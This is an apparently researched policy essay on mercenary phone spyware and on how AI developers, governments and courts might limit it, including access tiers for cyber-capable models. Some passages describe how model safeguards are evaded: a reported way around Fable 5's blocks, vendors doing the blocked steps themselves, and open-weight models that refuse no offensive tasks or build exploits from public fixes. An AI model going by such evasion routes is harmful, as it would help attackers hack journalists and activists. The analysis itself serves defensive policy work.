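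Demand for phone examinations comes in waves because Apple sends many warnings at once. A new round, first reported by the researcher Costin Raiu on 30 October, went to people in 110 countries, according to TechSpot's *Apple is warning iPhone users in 110 countries about mercenary spyware* (2026). Raiu noted that it was unrelated to the previous round. As an invented example, if a round produced 600 requests for help and the labs could examine 20 phones a week, the last person would wait 30 weeks. Even a few weeks' delay can matter because phones overwrite old records and the attacker may still have access.

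Helpers also have to deal with false alarms, since attackers can imitate Apple's warnings to steal passwords. According to TechRepublic, people can check a warning by signing in to their Apple account directly, where a real one appears at the top of the page. Apple's genuine warning emails never ask people to install anything or give a verification code.

Groups that help journalists and activists with digital security are short of stable funding. In January 2025 the United States froze most foreign aid and later cancelled much of it, including grants for this work. Private foundations and universities still support some of these groups, but a lab needs experienced staff year-round, and spyware vendors can offer the same people much higher salaries. The cuts probably do the most harm in countries where victims trusted only a local group enough to hand over their phones.

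Some of the work is already automated. In 2021, Amnesty published a free tool that can check a phone's records for traces of known spyware, such as a web address or program name, in minutes. A trained person still has to interpret unusual results, and new spyware may leave none of the traces the tool checks for. Android phones also tend to keep fewer useful records than iPhones. Google has tried to improve this with an optional log in Advanced Protection, which stores encrypted security records outside the phone, where spyware cannot easily delete them. The owner can then share the records with an expert.

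AI models could help with the records that don't match anything known. A model can read thousands of crash reports, pick out the few that look odd and suggest which program caused them. If a lab recovers a copy of the spyware, a model can help reconstruct its code, as it does when searching finished programs for flaws. That might let a small lab produce a list of traces within days and send it to groups like SHARE while other victims' phones still hold the evidence.

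No public spyware case appears to have depended on AI in this way so far. Sending a phone's records to an AI company would create a new risk, because the records can identify a journalist's sources, though a lab could run an open-weight model on its own computers instead. A false alarm could also make an activist abandon a safe phone and cut off colleagues, and a missed infection could leave the spyware in place. A specialist would still have to check the result, and AI cannot recover records that the spyware or an update has erased.

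## What can AI developers do?

A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can decide who uses it, see what they ask for and refuse some requests. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI used this control to give defenders early access to their best models for finding software flaws. Keeping those models away from spyware vendors is harder, because a vendor's requests look much like those of a firm that tests its clients' security.

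### Who got the models first

In April Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and set up Project Glasswing to let selected organisations use it for defensive work. Anthropic named 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 unnamed others got access because they build or maintain critical software. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. The credits pay for finding vulnerabilities, but Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in late May that the bottleneck was now checking and fixing them.

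In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries to join Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model with safeguards against misuse, according to the South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026).

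On 12 June the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to switch both models off for every customer to comply. It believed the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to selected organisations, according to *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026). Fable 5 later returned worldwide.

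Access has widened since then. In August Anthropic added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, its code-scanning product, and announced a $35 million fund for open-source security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). In October it reorganised its scheme for vetted security workers into three levels (*Cyber Verification Program*). Individuals and organisations can apply for Defense Access, which covers work such as analysing malware and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Only organisations can get Red Team Access, which also covers developing exploits for authorised tests. The highest level is for teams that test systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

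OpenAI started its own scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February and added more levels in April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI's published terms limit customers to authorised defensive work by their own staff and forbid them to share or resell access without permission. VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* lists Bank of America, Citi and Cisco among the early participants. OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits for cyber defence, according to Gend's *Trusted Access for Cyber*. SecurityBrief reported that OpenAI's free code scanning had reached more than 1,000 open-source projects.

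### Messengers and human rights labs

Apple makes iMessage and Google develops Android, so Glasswing gave the model to the companies behind most at-risk users' phones. The published list of launch partners leaves out some organisations that had access. Mozilla isn't on it, for example, but used Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws in Firefox. The list also doesn't name Signal, WhatsApp's owner Meta, the Tor Project, which makes a browser for anonymous use, or any human rights lab. The organisations that Anthropic has not named may include a messenger company, and the June group included some from the communications industry.

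AI developers who choose partners by how many people an attack could affect will favour popular software such as WhatsApp. They would leave out a tool that 5,000 journalists use to receive documents, even if a single break-in could send a source to prison.

A human rights lab can now apply for Defense Access as a nonprofit, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. The lab needs a paid plan, and Anthropic normally keeps the data the lab sends, which may be unacceptable if the lab has promised a hacked journalist confidentiality. Some organisations are exempt from data retention, but Anthropic does not mention an exemption for human rights work. A lab that examines other people's phones might also need the separate approval that Anthropic requires for work on behalf of customers.

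AI developers could offer such labs free use and an exemption at little cost. Anthropic's search of the OpenBSD operating system cost under $20,000, so 1% of the $100 million in credits would pay for at least 50 searches of that size. If labs could analyse more infected phones, vendors would probably suffer most, because a captured exploit soon stops working for all of a vendor's customers. Government buyers would face a greater risk of exposure. Lone criminals might be barely affected, since these labs mainly help people whom governments target.

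### Can a developer recognise a spyware vendor?

Helton's *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares the vetting schemes to the "know your customer" rules that make banks check who is opening an account. OpenAI's checks on individuals include a government identity document and, since September, a physical security key or similar device for signing in, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. A lone criminal has to risk using a real name or obtain someone else's identity, and a stolen password is much less useful without the device.

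AI developers would learn more about a security testing firm by asking who owns it and which governments buy from it than by checking its technical skill. To get Red Team Access, a firm can show Anthropic a professional accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. Anthropic doesn't list ownership or government customers among the evidence. An accreditation or credit proves that a firm is good at finding flaws, but so are spyware vendors, which are usually registered companies with offices and skilled staff. Discover-Tech, which delivered spyware through advertisements, was on Google's list of approved vendors for about six years.

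In a version of its *Cyber Verification Program* from earlier in October, Anthropic promised more caution towards organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because those organisations might pass the capability on. It also listed the risk that a government could compel an organisation to hand over its access. The current version omits these factors, though Anthropic may still apply them.

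A government can apply openly, since Anthropic accepts government teams that test their own systems. Someone with authority over each system must approve the test in advance, which rules out hacking a journalist's phone without the journalist's approval. But some governments, such as Britain's, use the same agency to defend computers and break into them. If a defensive team found a flaw in a popular phone, the AI developer would have to trust that team not to share it with colleagues who hack phones.

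### What the rules say about governments

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans customers from making tools that intercept communications or monitor a device without its owner's authorisation. It also bans tracking people's movements, communications or associations without their consent, including in police investigations. The policy doesn't exclude any industry outright, so a spyware vendor could use Anthropic's models for permitted work, such as securing its own servers. Anthropic may agree different terms with a government customer if it thinks the safeguards are adequate.

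In December 2025, Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* described narrow exceptions. The company might let carefully selected agencies analyse foreign intelligence, but it still banned domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations. It considered how much independent and democratic oversight an agency had.

OpenAI's rules leave more to its judgment. Its terms for governments in Trusted Access for Cyber forbid offensive operations, but its broader principles for national security work do not rule out intelligence or offensive military operations. They do rule out mass domestic surveillance, which OpenAI defines as surveillance of people within a government's own jurisdiction. That definition includes using AI to retaliate against people for exercising their rights, so it should protect a journalist whose own government is punishing them for their reporting. An exiled editor is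 outside that government's jurisdiction, and hacking one person is not mass surveillance. OpenAI says it considers human rights when choosing partners, so the editor's protection would depend mostly on that choice.

A government can penalize an AI developer for keeping such rules. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026). OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon also forbids mass domestic surveillance, so the Pentagon was evidently willing to accept some limits. A less wealthy company might find it harder to refuse a government that was also its largest customer.

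### Monitoring, bans and refusals

AI companies can close the accounts of customers who break their rules. *This is the kind of request that gets you banned by OpenAI* (Gülen, 2025) reports that in October 2025 OpenAI banned accounts linked to suspected Chinese government entities that had asked ChatGPT to design tools for monitoring social media. A ban does little to hinder a government that can open another account or move to a Chinese model. A ban may be a bigger problem for a lone criminal, particularly if the police can obtain the account's records.

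Monitoring may deter spyware vendors more than bans do. A zero-day is worth millions only while it stays secret. If a vendor found one with a monitored model, the AI developer might have a record of the flaw and could report it to the phone maker. Anthropic, for example, keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. Intelligence agencies and cautious vendors would probably prefer to run a model on their own computers, even a weaker one.

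AI developers can also train models to refuse dangerous requests and use separate programs called classifiers to block them. For Fable 5, Anthropic aims to stop people from building, improving or spreading spyware and other malware, developing exploits, including zero-click exploits, and searching for flaws that other widely available models could not find. It allows ordinary defensive work such as fixing known flaws, analysing logs and taking malware apart to study it. Approved customers with Red Team Access can develop exploits for authorised tests, so a vendor that passed the identity checks would also avoid one of the main blocks.

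These refusals most hinder people who need the model to do everything. A criminal with no more training than the Anthropic engineers who got an exploit overnight would first have to get past Fable 5's blocks, but a vendor's specialists can do the blocked parts themselves and still save time on the rest. Anthropic suspects that no company can yet make a model that can't be tricked, so it also relies on monitoring to catch people who get past the blocks.

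None of these controls work once a model's weights are public, because anyone can download the model, run it unobserved and remove its safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI.

### What is a six-month head start worth?

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight models* that the best open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones on cybersecurity. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute had put the gap at four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The institute tested models on 70 separate hacking tasks and on attacks against simulated company networks. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the tasks as the best models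 released four months earlier, but was almost seven months behind on the networks. It cost about $6 per solved task, compared with $15 for Claude Opus 4.6.

The two estimates come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap grew between July and October. AISI also warned that open-weight models might not keep pace with the unusually large improvement that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. If they kept pace and the gap stayed at six to seven months, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would have arrived in October or early November. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have such a model within six to 12 months.

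A head start protects a phone only if its maker finds and fixes a flaw, and the owner installs the fix, before attackers have a model that can find it:

days to spare = head start − days to find and fix the flaw − days until the owner installs the fix

Suppose the maker takes 60 days to find and fix a flaw. Six and a half months is about 200 days, and four months is about 120:

| Owner installs the fix after | With a 200-day head start | With a 120-day head start |
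|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 130 days to spare | 50 days to spare |
| 150 days | 10 days too late | 90 days too late |
| Never | No protection | No protection |

These numbers are invented, but 60 days is plausible for a well-run company, since Mozilla fixed 423 flaws in April. A maker with a long backlog could use up the whole head start before releasing a fix.

The calculation assumes that attackers have to find the flaw themselves, but a published fix can lead them to it much sooner. On 29 October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, another open-weight model, had used Firefox fixes to build working exploits for six releases before users could install the updates. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000 and needed one click from the victim. This was possible because Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so the repaired code appears before the update. Apple keeps much of its code private until release,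 which gives attackers less warning.

When defenders use the head start to fix a flaw in time, they hinder vendors, governments and lone criminals alike, and the AI developer doesn't have to recognise any of them. The vendor may lose an exploit it already has, its government customers may lose access until it finds a replacement, and the criminal may have fewer unfixed flaws left to find. If defenders keep getting each new model first, they would always be searching with a model several months ahead of any that attackers could download.

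This advantage is smaller against a government with access to an equally good closed model. A government could get that access by training its own model, though few could afford one that good, or by pressuring a company in its jurisdiction. The June order showed how quickly the United States could cut off Anthropic's customers. An order to help find flaws in phones would be different and would demand more of a company, but a government whose courts are less independent might have little trouble enforcing it.

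### The case against restriction

Restricted release lets a few companies choose who can use the best tools to defend themselves. According to SecurityBrief, OpenAI itself considers it neither practical nor appropriate to decide this centrally, and wants access to depend on verification and accountability. But verification also excludes people, such as volunteers who help activists in secret and may not want to give an American company a passport and a description of their work.

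The early partners were mostly large American companies. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that only a small number of undisclosed Indian organisations got access during June, although India has hundreds of millions of internet users. The US government's role makes this limited access a bigger problem for defenders abroad. If Citizen Lab in Canada or SHARE Foundation in Serbia had been relying on Mythos 5 on 12 June, it would have lost access that day. Some democracies and American allies hack journalists, so favouring friendly states would not keep the models from everyone who might misuse them.

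Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that restricting access can no longer keep these capabilities from malicious actors because open-weight models have caught up too much. This is more convincing about vendors and governments, which have the staff to run such a model themselves, than about people who would struggle to use one. It also doesn't show that holding back Mythos Preview in April was a mistake. Mozilla released fixes for hundreds of Firefox flaws that month, before Anthropic had offered the public a similar model.

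The case against restricting access to a model gets stronger the longer the restriction lasts. Once attackers can download a comparable model, keeping a small lab out protects few people and deprives the lab of a useful tool. Anthropic's decision to offer Mythos to individual defenders in October, six months after Glasswing began, fits that reasoning. The small lab can also download the comparable open-weight model. Its model would be older than the one Apple and Google use, but the lab could analyse a journalist's phone without sending the records to anyone, and no company or government could switch the model off.

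## What can governments and courts do?

AI developers cannot recall a model that anyone can download, but governments still decide what their own agencies may buy and whom they may hack. They can also punish spyware vendors, and courts can make vendors and foreign states pay their victims. Several of these measures work only because most governments rely on others to find exploits for them, and AI could reduce that reliance.

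### Blacklists and sanctions

The United States puts pressure on foreign vendors in two main ways. The Commerce Department can add them to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, so that American companies need a licence to export technology to them. The Treasury can impose harsher sanctions, which freeze a person's or company's assets in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with them.

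In 2021, the US Commerce Department put NSO Group and Candiru on its Entity List, which restricts US exports to them. The listing badly hurt NSO's finances, and US officials said in May 2025 that they would not seek to remove the company, according to Stars and Stripes (2025). The law firm Miller & Chevalier found that the department neither added anyone to the list nor removed anyone from it in the first half of 2026.

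However, the list restricts exports to a company, not who may own it, so American investors were able to buy NSO in late 2025. NSO's new executive chairman, David Friedman, was Donald Trump's bankruptcy lawyer and later his ambassador to Israel. The Office of Rep. Summer Lee reports in *Rep. Summer Lee Demands Answers from Dept. of Commerce* (2026) that Friedman expects the administration to be open to using NSO's technology. NSO has also argued in court that an American agency will foreseeably use Pegasus. The US government could therefore become a customer of a company it has blacklisted.

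Blacklisting didn't put Candiru out of business either. Attackers used its spyware against Al Jazeera in 2024 and 2025, at least two years after the listing. But Candiru, now called Saito Tech, hired a Washington law firm to get itself off the list, according to Tech Policy Press, so the listing was presumably hurting its business.

Intellexa, the maker of Predator, faced both measures. In 2024 the Treasury sanctioned seven people connected with the company, including its founder, Tal Dilian. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, reports that the Treasury also targeted a company that had allegedly enabled tens of millions of dollars of Intellexa's transactions. The Record's *Treasury removes sanctions for three executives tied to spyware maker Intellexa* reports that researchers found signs of new customers in several countries a few months after the first sanctions. It adds that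 use of Predator seemed to slow in 2025, possibly because of the sanctions, but Intellexa had also changed how it named its internet domains, which may have made it harder to track.

At the end of December 2025 the Treasury lifted its sanctions on three of the seven people, but not on Dilian. According to Satter, the Treasury said each of the three had "demonstrated measures to separate themselves" from Intellexa. A Greek court convicted one of them, Sara Hamou, about two months later. Her conviction concerned past conduct, so it doesn't prove the Treasury wrong about her current work, but the Treasury has not published its evidence.

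The Atlantic Council wants the United States to keep up this pressure, even though it expects AI to make sanctions less effective by cutting vendors' costs. Sanctions also bar American AI companies from serving a sanctioned vendor, which could cut it off from the best models for finding flaws. The vendor could still download an older open-weight model.

### What American agencies may buy

In March 2023 President Biden issued an executive order barring federal agencies from using commercial spyware that threatens American security or that foreign actors have misused. Crowell & Moring's *Spy Games* explains that misuse includes suppressing free expression or peaceful assembly. Selling to a government that has committed gross human rights violations also counts, even if the spyware played no part in them. Agencies may still test and study such spyware, and they can sometimes get a temporary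 waiver.

The order gives vendors a commercial reason to turn down abusive customers, because American agencies have a lot of money to spend. *Curbing the proliferation of commercial spyware starts at the demand-side*, from the Dutch research institute Clingendael, similarly argues that governments should start with their own purchases.

The hardest test of the order so far has been a $2 million contract between Paragon and ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. According to Access Now, the government paused the contract in October 2024, a week after it became public, to check that the contract complied with the order. News broke on 1 September 2025 that ICE was lifting the pause. By then an American private equity firm had bought Paragon and merged it with a company in Virginia.

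The grounds for a ban that Crowell & Moring lists include misuse by foreign customers, whoever owns the vendor. The hacking of an Italian journalist with Paragon's spyware should therefore have counted against the contract despite this sale. Quintin, a technologist at the digital rights group EFF, wrote that the sale let ICE get around the order, but that reading treats the order as banning only spyware under foreign control.

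ICE closed out the contract in January 2026, according to Michigan Public (2026). On 1 April its acting director, Todd Lyons, told lawmakers in a letter that he had approved the use of a spyware tool against fentanyl traffickers and foreign terrorist organisations. He did not name the tool, but Access Now takes it to be Paragon's. KETR (2026) reports that Lyons said he had certified that using the tool complied with the 2023 order, so the order was evidently still in force.

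Outsiders cannot check that certification. According to Wyoming Public Media (2026), ICE's parent department said the agency had not signed another contract with Paragon but would not say whether ICE still had access through a third party. The Office of Rep. Summer Lee says the department withheld the documents lawmakers needed to verify its safeguards. When 404 Media sued for the contract, ICE released a copy with almost all the important parts blacked out.

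The order also applies only to commercial spyware. An agency that used an AI model to find flaws and wrote its own spyware would not need to certify anything under the order. The order has never covered in-house tools, but until now few agencies could build them for phones.

### Export licences and the Pall Mall Process

Spyware vendors usually need a licence from their own government to sell abroad. Israel's defence ministry licenses NSO's sales, for example, and in 2021 it reportedly cut the number of countries eligible for such exports from 102 to 37. Licensing can work well if the government granting it cares how the customer will use the product, but it does little if that government wants the sale for diplomatic reasons or if a reseller in another country handles the sale.

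Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to get governments to agree on common rules for the trade in commercial hacking tools. Its voluntary code for states came out of a meeting in Paris in April 2025, according to the UK government, and 27 countries have signed it. Under the code, governments are meant to license each export for a specific customer and purpose, and to consider the risk that the customer will use it for internal repression. They are also meant to explore ways of excluding irresponsible vendors from government contracts, and to have an independent body review their own hacking.

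Guidelines for companies followed on 11 November 2026. Martin (2026) reports in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* that 14 of the 43 countries at the meeting endorsed them, including the United States, Germany and Italy, a former Paragon customer. Under the guidelines, vendors should vet customers, watch for abuse, and stop sales and support when there is a credible risk of serious misuse. Vendors that ignore them face no penalties, so any pressure has to come from the governments that buy spyware and license its export.

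Access Now had pushed for mandatory "kill switches" that would let a vendor shut down a customer's spyware. The final text does not require them, according to *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026). Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, an American research institute, told Starks that no clear system exists for tracking what countries do to carry out their promises. It is therefore hard to say whether the code has changed any government's behaviour.

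The code's drafters wrote in 2025 that AI was likely to make intrusion tools more available and harder to regulate, and AI was a major topic at the November meeting, but neither text has a clear answer to the problem. Chatham House (2024) found that many states buy hacking tools instead of building their own. Export licences give the vendor's government some influence over those states, but it loses that influence if they use a downloaded model to find the flaws themselves, because no exploit then crosses a border.

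### WhatsApp's case against NSO

WhatsApp sued NSO over the 2019 attacks on about 1,400 of its users. In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton found NSO liable, and in May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation plus about $167 million in punitive damages. The judge later ruled the punitive award excessive, as Kovacs (2025), in *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*, reports. She limited it to nine times the compensation:

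$444,719 × 9 ≈ $4.0 million in punitive damages, or about $4.4 million in total

The reduced award is roughly $3,200 for each person targeted. Mexican authorities alone have disclosed paying NSO $61 million, so a vendor could treat damages of this size as an ordinary business expense. The original award would have been much harder to pay.

The judge also permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp and its users, and NSO appealed. The ban may matter more than the money because WhatsApp is on so many phones, but it applies to only one vendor and one service. It would not have covered the attack on the Serbian student, which came through iMessage.

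In June 2026 Meta, which owns WhatsApp, asked the judge to hold NSO in contempt for breaking the ban. Meta had disrupted attempts to trick users into clicking malicious links and connected them to NSO, according to *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (The Straits Times, 2026). A Meta investigator had also found 23 new WhatsApp accounts that resembled ones NSO had used for testing. But Meta withheld the markers it had used to make the connection (Rijo, 2026, *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts*).

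The judge rejected the request on 16 October. In her view, WhatsApp "took a calculated risk" by limiting the detail in its evidence (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). WhatsApp feared that revealing its methods would teach vendors how to avoid them. Apple dropped its case against NSO in 2024 for a similar reason. A court can let only the other side's lawyers and experts see secret evidence, but a leak would be so useful to a spyware vendor that WhatsApp may not want to risk it.

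The ban covers deceptive links as well as zero-days, so cheaper exploits would not weaken it. They could make a breach harder to prove, because a vendor that can afford to change its exploits and servers often will leave fewer markers that match its earlier attacks.

### Victims against foreign states

Victims can also sue the government that hacked them. Foreign states normally have immunity in another country's courts, but British law makes an exception for personal injury caused by "an act or omission in the United Kingdom". Saeed Shehabi and Moosa Mohammed, two Bahraini dissidents living in Britain, say that Bahrain infected their computers with FinSpy spyware from 2011 and that learning of this caused them psychiatric harm. Bahrain replied that its agents had acted from abroad, so the exception did not apply.

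The UK Supreme Court's *The Kingdom of Bahrain (Appellant) v Shehabi and another (Respondents)* (2026) rejected that defence in July by three votes to two. The majority held that hacking a computer in Britain is an act in Britain, wherever the hacker sits, and compared it to an explosion caused by a remotely controlled drone. Lord Leggatt, dissenting, argued that an agent who types commands in Bahrain acts in Bahrain and only the effects are in Britain. In his view, the majority had put Britain in breach of international law. The ruling is the first of its kind by a leading national court, according to the Blavatnik School of Government. No court has yet decided whether Bahrain did what the two men allege.

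In a similar case, Ghanem Al-Masarir, a Saudi satirist in London, sued Saudi Arabia over Pegasus infections and a physical attack. In 2026 the High Court awarded him about £100,000 for psychiatric injury and more than £2.5 million for lost earnings, because depression had ended his YouTube career, according to *U.K. Supreme Court Opens Door for Spyware Victims to Sue Foreign States* (Anstis, Krapiva and Pundyk, 2026). Saudi Arabia had stopped defending the case, so nobody has tested such evidence against a determined opponent. Collecting the money may also be difficult, because British law protects most property of foreign states from seizure.

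At least four more people have brought claims in Britain against Bahrain, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Rwanda. To use the exception to state immunity, they have to show an injury or damage to property. A journalist whose sources were exposed but who did not become ill probably could not use it. Suing is harder in the United States, where courts have required the whole wrongful act to take place on American soil.

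In a case about British mass surveillance of people abroad, the European Court of Human Rights used the opposite reasoning, holding that the interference took place in Britain, where the agencies worked. Anstis and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with the British ruling. An exile in London can use the British approach against Bahrain, and someone outside Europe may be able to use the European court's approach against a European state.

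These cases do not depend on whether the government bought its exploit or found it with AI. The victim still has to prove who was responsible. Spyware that a government builds itself could make this harder, because labs may miss a tool they have never seen. But if they do find it, proving responsibility could be easier, because the tool has only one likely user, whereas dozens of governments might have used Pegasus.

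### Who learns of a flaw first?

When a government learns of a flaw, it can tell the manufacturer or keep it secret to use for hacking. American agencies are supposed to submit newly found flaws to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which officials from several agencies weigh the benefits of hacking against the risk to everyone who uses the product. The process's public charter, from 2017, favours disclosure. In the year to September 2023 the government disclosed 39 flaws, including ten that it had previously decided to keep. It did not say how many others it was still keeping.

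The review process can miss a flaw when an agency buys access to a device instead of the details of how the flaw works. After the FBI paid an outside company to open the San Bernardino attacker's iPhone in 2016, it said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had not bought the technical details. A police force that uses Pegasus or GrayKey is in much the same position.

AI could overwhelm such a process. Suppose an agency's model finds 2,000 flaws in a year and the officials can review 100. If the agency may keep every flaw until they decide, it ends the year with at least 1,900 unreviewed flaws. If it must disclose every flaw they have not approved for keeping, manufacturers learn of those 1,900 instead. The default would matter far more than the officials' judgment about any one flaw. The charter's yearly review of retained flaws may also be too slow if phone makers can use AI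 to find the same flaws within months.

Disclosing flaws in bulk would add to manufacturers' workload when they already struggle to fix the flaws they find with their own models. The agency could help by sending a tested fix with each report and by starting with the flaws it knows are most useful for breaking into phones.

Since 2021, China has required manufacturers to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them. The rule also restricts what researchers may publish or send abroad before a fix exists. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso reported in 2023 that the ministry shares these reports with bodies connected to China's main civilian intelligence agency. If a manufacturer takes 60 days to fix a flaw, the state could know about it for 58 days before anyone can install the fix.

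The more flaws a Chinese phone maker finds with AI, the more early reports the state receives. Some will concern open-source libraries or chip software that foreign phones also use. The reporting duty helps state hackers most when fixes are slow, and will help them less if manufacturers learn to release fixes within days.

The European Union's new rule is narrower. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report any flaw that they know attackers are exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours and fuller details within 72 hours to a national incident-response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency. They do not have to report flaws that they find with AI if nobody has exploited them, so a mass search of a phone's code would not give governments a stockpile of unexploited flaws.

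The reports could still help a state that hacks. In 2023 dozens of security experts warned that governments might use details of unfixed flaws for spying. A report could also tip off the attacker. If a European agency were using spyware and the response team shared a report about the exploit with it, the agency might learn of the discovery before its targets did. But national teams can also warn other organisations, which may shorten the time an exploit keeps working.

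The Pall Mall code asks states only to define a process for deciding what to do with flaws. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that governments that sign it do not have to tell manufacturers about the zero-days they buy or exploit.

### Warrants, notice and journalists

In many democracies, police need a judge's permission to hack a phone. In Britain, a minister and an independent commissioner must both approve most hacking by the intelligence agencies. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 2025 that police may not use spyware to read messages when investigating crimes with a maximum sentence of three years or less.

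Requiring a separate warrant for each target limits hacking whatever exploits cost. If each application took officials 20 hours, hacking 500 people would take 10,000 hours of paperwork, even if the exploit were free. This limit disappears if one warrant can cover a whole organisation or a vaguely described group, so lawmakers who expect cheap exploits have a reason to rule such warrants out. Judges also need the time and technical help to question the applications they receive.

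Telling people they were hacked lets them challenge it afterwards. American wiretap law generally requires notice within 90 days of the end of the surveillance, though a judge can postpone it. German police must also inform targets once doing so no longer endangers the investigation. Intelligence agencies usually have no such duty, and they carry out much of the hacking that matters to journalists. Targets would not have to rely on Apple to detect the hacking if the state notified them.

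The European Media Freedom Act has given journalists extra protection since August 2025. EU governments may put spyware on a journalist's device only to investigate serious crimes, and they need prior approval from a court or another independent authority except in urgent cases. The journalist has a right to be told afterwards and to go to court. The law also covers some people close to journalists, because a government might otherwise hack an editor's partner to identify the editor's sources.

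The text has important weaknesses. It respects member states' responsibility for national security under the EU treaties, which a government could treat as permission to hack journalists on security grounds. It also offers nothing to most students, activists and opposition politicians, and it does not apply in Serbia, which is not an EU member.

### Built-in access

Green predicts that governments which run out of flaws to exploit will demand built-in access to encrypted services. Some governments have already demanded it. In early 2025 the press reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to users' encrypted cloud backups. Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from Britain that February. American officials said in August 2025 that Britain had dropped the demand, but by October there were reports of a new order limited to British users.

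Other governments have proposed broader laws. The European Commission published a plan in June 2025 to find technical ways for police to reach encrypted data. A Canadian bill introduced the same month would have let the government order communications companies to build in access for investigators, unless this would create a "systemic vulnerability". That spring, the French parliament rejected a similar duty for messaging apps, which had been proposed as part of a law on drug trafficking.

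Proposals to give governments access to encrypted data use several designs. A company could keep a spare key to stored data and use it when a court orders it to. It could also add a hidden participant to a conversation, as two British intelligence officials suggested in 2018, so that the sender's phone encrypts each message for the police as well as for the recipient. This resembles the linked devices that attackers have added to Signal accounts, except that the company would have to stop the app from showing the extra participant. Alternatively, the app could check messages on the phone before encrypting them and report suspicious ones.

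Supporters say built-in access would be more orderly than hacking. A company could check each warrant, count the requests and challenge those that looked unlawful. Police would not have to leave flaws open in everyone's phones, and public money would not go to vendors that also supply abusive governments. These are real advantages over Pegasus. The argument for built-in access is also stronger if Green is right, because police could no longer say that hacking met their most important needs.

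The main objection is that Apple would have to build the same mechanism for every country where it does business. A British court might approve only serious cases, but Apple would find it hard to refuse a government whose courts approve everything. Access systems are also valuable targets for hackers. In 2024 it emerged that Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. The added code would also give attackers with AI more mistakes to find.

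For the people surveillance states target, built-in access would be worse than cheap exploits. Unlike an exploit, it would work on fully updated phones for as long as the law requiring it lasted, at almost no extra cost per person. Companies might notify users of government requests, as some do for other data, but governments often forbid this.

### Which measures need exploits to be scarce?

Measures aimed at vendors mostly affect how many governments can hack phones and what it costs them. Disclosure rules affect how long access lasts, and courts affect whether an attack has consequences.

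| Measure | What it mainly changes | If exploits become cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklists and sanctions | Cost, and number of governments with access | Weaker, because governments can replace vendors |
| Limits on agencies' purchases | Number of governments with access | Unchanged for bought tools, no effect on homemade ones |
| Export licences | Number of governments with access | Weaker, because fewer exploits need to cross a border |
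| Disclosing flaws to manufacturers | How long access lasts | Depends on how many flaws remain and how fast makers fix them |
| Lawsuits against vendors | Consequences | Still possible, but fewer attacks may involve a vendor |
| Lawsuits against states | Consequences | Unchanged, if victims can prove who hacked them |
| Warrants and notice | Cost per target, detection and consequences | Unchanged, where agencies obey the law |
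| Built-in access | Lowers cost and makes access last longer | Unchanged, because it needs no exploit |

Disclosure is the hardest measure to judge, because nobody knows how many exploitable flaws phones have. If there are thousands, disclosing 39 a year makes little difference, and it would help only to disclose flaws in bulk and fix them quickly.

Warrants, notice to targets and lawsuits against states can work even when exploits are plentiful, but only if courts are independent. They are therefore strongest in countries where the police are already fairly restrained. A government that ignores its own courts can still lose in a foreign court, which is why the British ruling matters to exiles. People who stay at home have fewer options. Serbia has signed the European Convention on Human Rights, so the student whose phone was infected could eventually take a case to the European Court of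 Human Rights, but would normally have to try the Serbian courts first.
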